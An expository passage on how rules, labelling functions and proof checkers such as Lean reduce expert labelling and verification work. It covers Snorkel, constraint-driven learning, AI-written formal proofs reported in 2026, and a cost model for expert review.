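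Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, measured the saving directly. Their program divided the references in scientific papers into fields such as author, title and date. They wrote 11 rules for it. For example, each field can appear only once, a new field can start only at a punctuation mark, and "pp." belongs to the page numbers. The program then worked as follows:

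1. Learn from a few labelled references.
2. Label 1,000 unlabelled references, choosing labels that the model finds likely but subtracting a penalty for each violation of a rule.
3. Learn again from these labels, then average the result with the original model, which gets a tenth of the weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been five rounds.

The table shows the percentage of words and punctuation marks that the program assigned to the right field in new references. Each column adds something to the one before.

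| Labelled references | No rules | Rules applied to the new references | Unlabelled references added | Rules used in training too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 55.1 | 66.6 | 72.5 | 76.0 |
| 20 | 70.1 | 81.1 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| 300 | 86.1 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 93.6 |

With the rules and the unlabelled text added, 20 labelled references did as well as 300 alone, so these additions replaced 280 labels. On advertisements for rented flats, 15 labelled examples and 14 rules did slightly better than 100 labelled examples without rules. Most of the gain from 70.1 to 86.1 came from applying the rules to the program's answers, which requires no retraining.

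The experiment needed more than twenty labels, though. The researchers used additional labelled references to choose the size of the penalty, and another 100 to measure accuracy.

Many of their rules also had exceptions. For example, some correctly labelled advertisements change topic without punctuation. With 100 labelled advertisements, accuracy rose from 76.3 to 78.7 per cent when the program could never break the rule, and to 80.6 per cent when it could break it for a moderate penalty. A rule with exceptions can still reduce the number of labels needed if strong evidence can override it.

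*Snorkel* (2017) describes a system whose users write *labelling functions*, short programs that each label an example or abstain. For example, a function might label two people as married if the word "wife" appears between their names. These functions are noisy judgments written as code, and the system estimates how reliable each one is without access to correct answers, as Dawid and Skene did for human judges.

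In a user study of Snorkel, biomedical researchers with little or no experience of the system took a seven-hour course, including two and a half hours writing functions to find married couples in news articles. For comparison, the Snorkel team trained models on about 2,500 hand labels, the number crowd workers could produce in seven hours at ten seconds each. The 14 researchers who wrote functions got an average F1 score of 30.4, against 20.9 for the models trained on hand labels, and eight of them matched or beat those models. Their scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so the number of hand labels that functions can replace depends heavily on who writes them.

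The study compared equal hours of work, but an hour of a biomedical researcher's time costs more than an hour of a crowd worker's. Everyone on the course could also already program. The larger saving comes from reusing good functions. The team's own 11 functions produced a model that scored 54.2, the same as one trained on the full set of crowd labels. Those labels took about 185 hours to produce, if workers labelled all 22,195 training examples three times at the same speed. On links between chemicals and diseases, the model trained on hand labels scored slightly higher, at 47.3 to 45.3.

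More recent exchange rates vary widely. In Yin and colleagues' 2025 protocol, about 2.2 specialist answers were worth one ordinary label with four options. In Wen and colleagues' 2025 work, 5,000 labels from Claude 4 Sonnet were worth more than 512 but fewer than 5,000 human labels. In FinBalance, from 2026, feedback about mismatched totals improved the models' balance sheets without new labels, though the models then missed more contradictions. Each rate depends on the judgments the developer starts with and the mistakes the rule exposes, so a developer would have to measure it again for a new task.

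### When a proof checker replaces the reader

Formal mathematics comes closest to satisfying all five premises. Each step of a proof must follow from earlier ones, and a proof checker such as Lean can detect any violation without human judgment. One valid proof is enough, so nobody has to choose among the proofs that pass. Training a system to pass the check can only teach it to write valid proofs of the formal statement.

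On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The *permanent* is a sum of products of entries, and the *determinant* subtracts some of those products instead of adding them. We can calculate the determinant quickly, but the proofs establish that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width, *n*.

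Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's lower bound as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). This outgrows every fixed power *n*ᶜ, which is 2 to the power of *c* log *n*. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof comes with a 70-page paper and 73,000 lines of Lean code. Lean checked every step before any human mathematician did. This saves a lot of human checking by historical standards. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took people months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

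But Lean can't determine whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. As 新智元 points out, someone still has to check for missing conditions and altered definitions. VP ≠ VNP is about calculations that can reuse intermediate results any number of times. If the formal definition forbade reuse, Lean could accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem. A reader must also check which number systems the theorem covers. In systems where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate.

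The formal and written versions of a result sometimes differ. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but anyone who relies on the exact running time needs to know which bound Lean checked. OpenAI arranged for three complexity theorists, including the two who introduced the hypothesis, to verify and study the proof.

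A checker also doesn't help people understand a proof. In October, Aaronson (2026) described an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The proof had a Lean certificate, but apparently nobody understood it yet. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

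### The falling cost of formal proofs

Until recently, translating a proof into a form that Lean can check took so much expert work that it rarely saved effort over reading the proof. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example from a short, well-known proof about randomised algorithms. One step needs *n*ᵏ × 2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input. Mathematicians pass over this because it is true for all long inputs. With *k* = 3, however, it fails for lengths from 2 to 9, and Lean requires a separate argument for those. The proof also relies on the fact that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time. This is so obvious that the blog's original account left it out, but it is very complicated to formalise.

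AI systems now do much of the work of formalising proofs. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem started in 2024 with a five-year grant. Dozens of Claude agents finished the task in 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Formalising and verifying OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow took 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) puts the computing cost of OpenAI's ten August results at about $2,000 in total.

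These savings don't make the formal statement easier to read. Its difficulty depends on its definitions and hardly at all on the length of the proof. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, but most people who remember some algebra can check the statement, which is only that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. VP ≠ VNP has a much shorter formal proof, but readers must know what an algebraic circuit is to check its statement.

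### The expert work that remains

Outside mathematics, experts have more left to do. They must write and test the rules, supply some reliable reference answers, and examine the cases that fail. Suppose an expert needs *t* hours to judge an answer and W hours to write the rules, and also judges *m* reference answers. If a share *f* of the N answers fails the check and goes to the expert, the total is

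W + *mt* + *f*N*t*

hours, compared with N*t* for judging everything. The rules save time once

N > (W + *mt*) / ((1 − *f*)*t*).

An expert who takes ten minutes to judge an answer would need about 1,667 hours to judge 10,000. If the expert instead spends 20 hours writing rules, judges 100 reference answers and then judges only the answers that fail the rules, the total falls to about 203 hours when a tenth fail. At that failure rate, the rules save time once there are more than about 245 answers. If 40 per cent fail, the total rises to about 703 hours, nearly all of it spent on failures. A rule that raises many false alarms can therefore use far more expert time than it took to write.

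The calculation leaves out the cost of the noisy judgments and assumes that nobody needs to look at answers that pass. Suppose the system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the check never rejects a right answer. If the check catches 80 per cent of the mistakes, 2.2 per cent of the answers that pass will be wrong, rising to 7.2 per cent if it catches 30 per cent.

Reference answers can show which of these situations a supervisor is in. If an expert judges 100 randomly chosen answers that passed and finds no mistakes, the error rate among passing answers is probably below 3 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence). Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 answers without a mistake. The required sample is nearly the same size for 10,000 answers as for a million, so as the task grows, reference answers need fewer expert judgments relative to direct labelling. But the supervisor needs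 new reference answers whenever the system or the kind of question changes.

Language models can draft the rules too, which reduces W. An expert still has to read the draft, because a computer will enforce a wrong rule as strictly as a right one. A mathematician has to read a formal statement for the same reason.

### Essays and strategies

Few hard rules apply to an essay. A program can check its length, confirm that its quotations appear in the sources and compare its dates with a reference work, but a dull essay can pass all of these checks. If a teacher spends 40 minutes marking an essay, ten of them on quotations and facts, automating those checks perfectly would save at most a quarter of the time. Comparing essays in pairs doesn't add a hard rule, because a reader can prefer essay A to B, B to C and C to A without making a mistake.

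A business strategy has to obey more rules. Its budget must add up, and a factory can't ship goods before it opens. These rules can expose an impossible plan, but they don't help much in predicting whether customers will want the product. Experts may disagree about that, and the sales figures that could settle it may be years away. Those figures will also cover only the strategy the company chose, not the ones it rejected.
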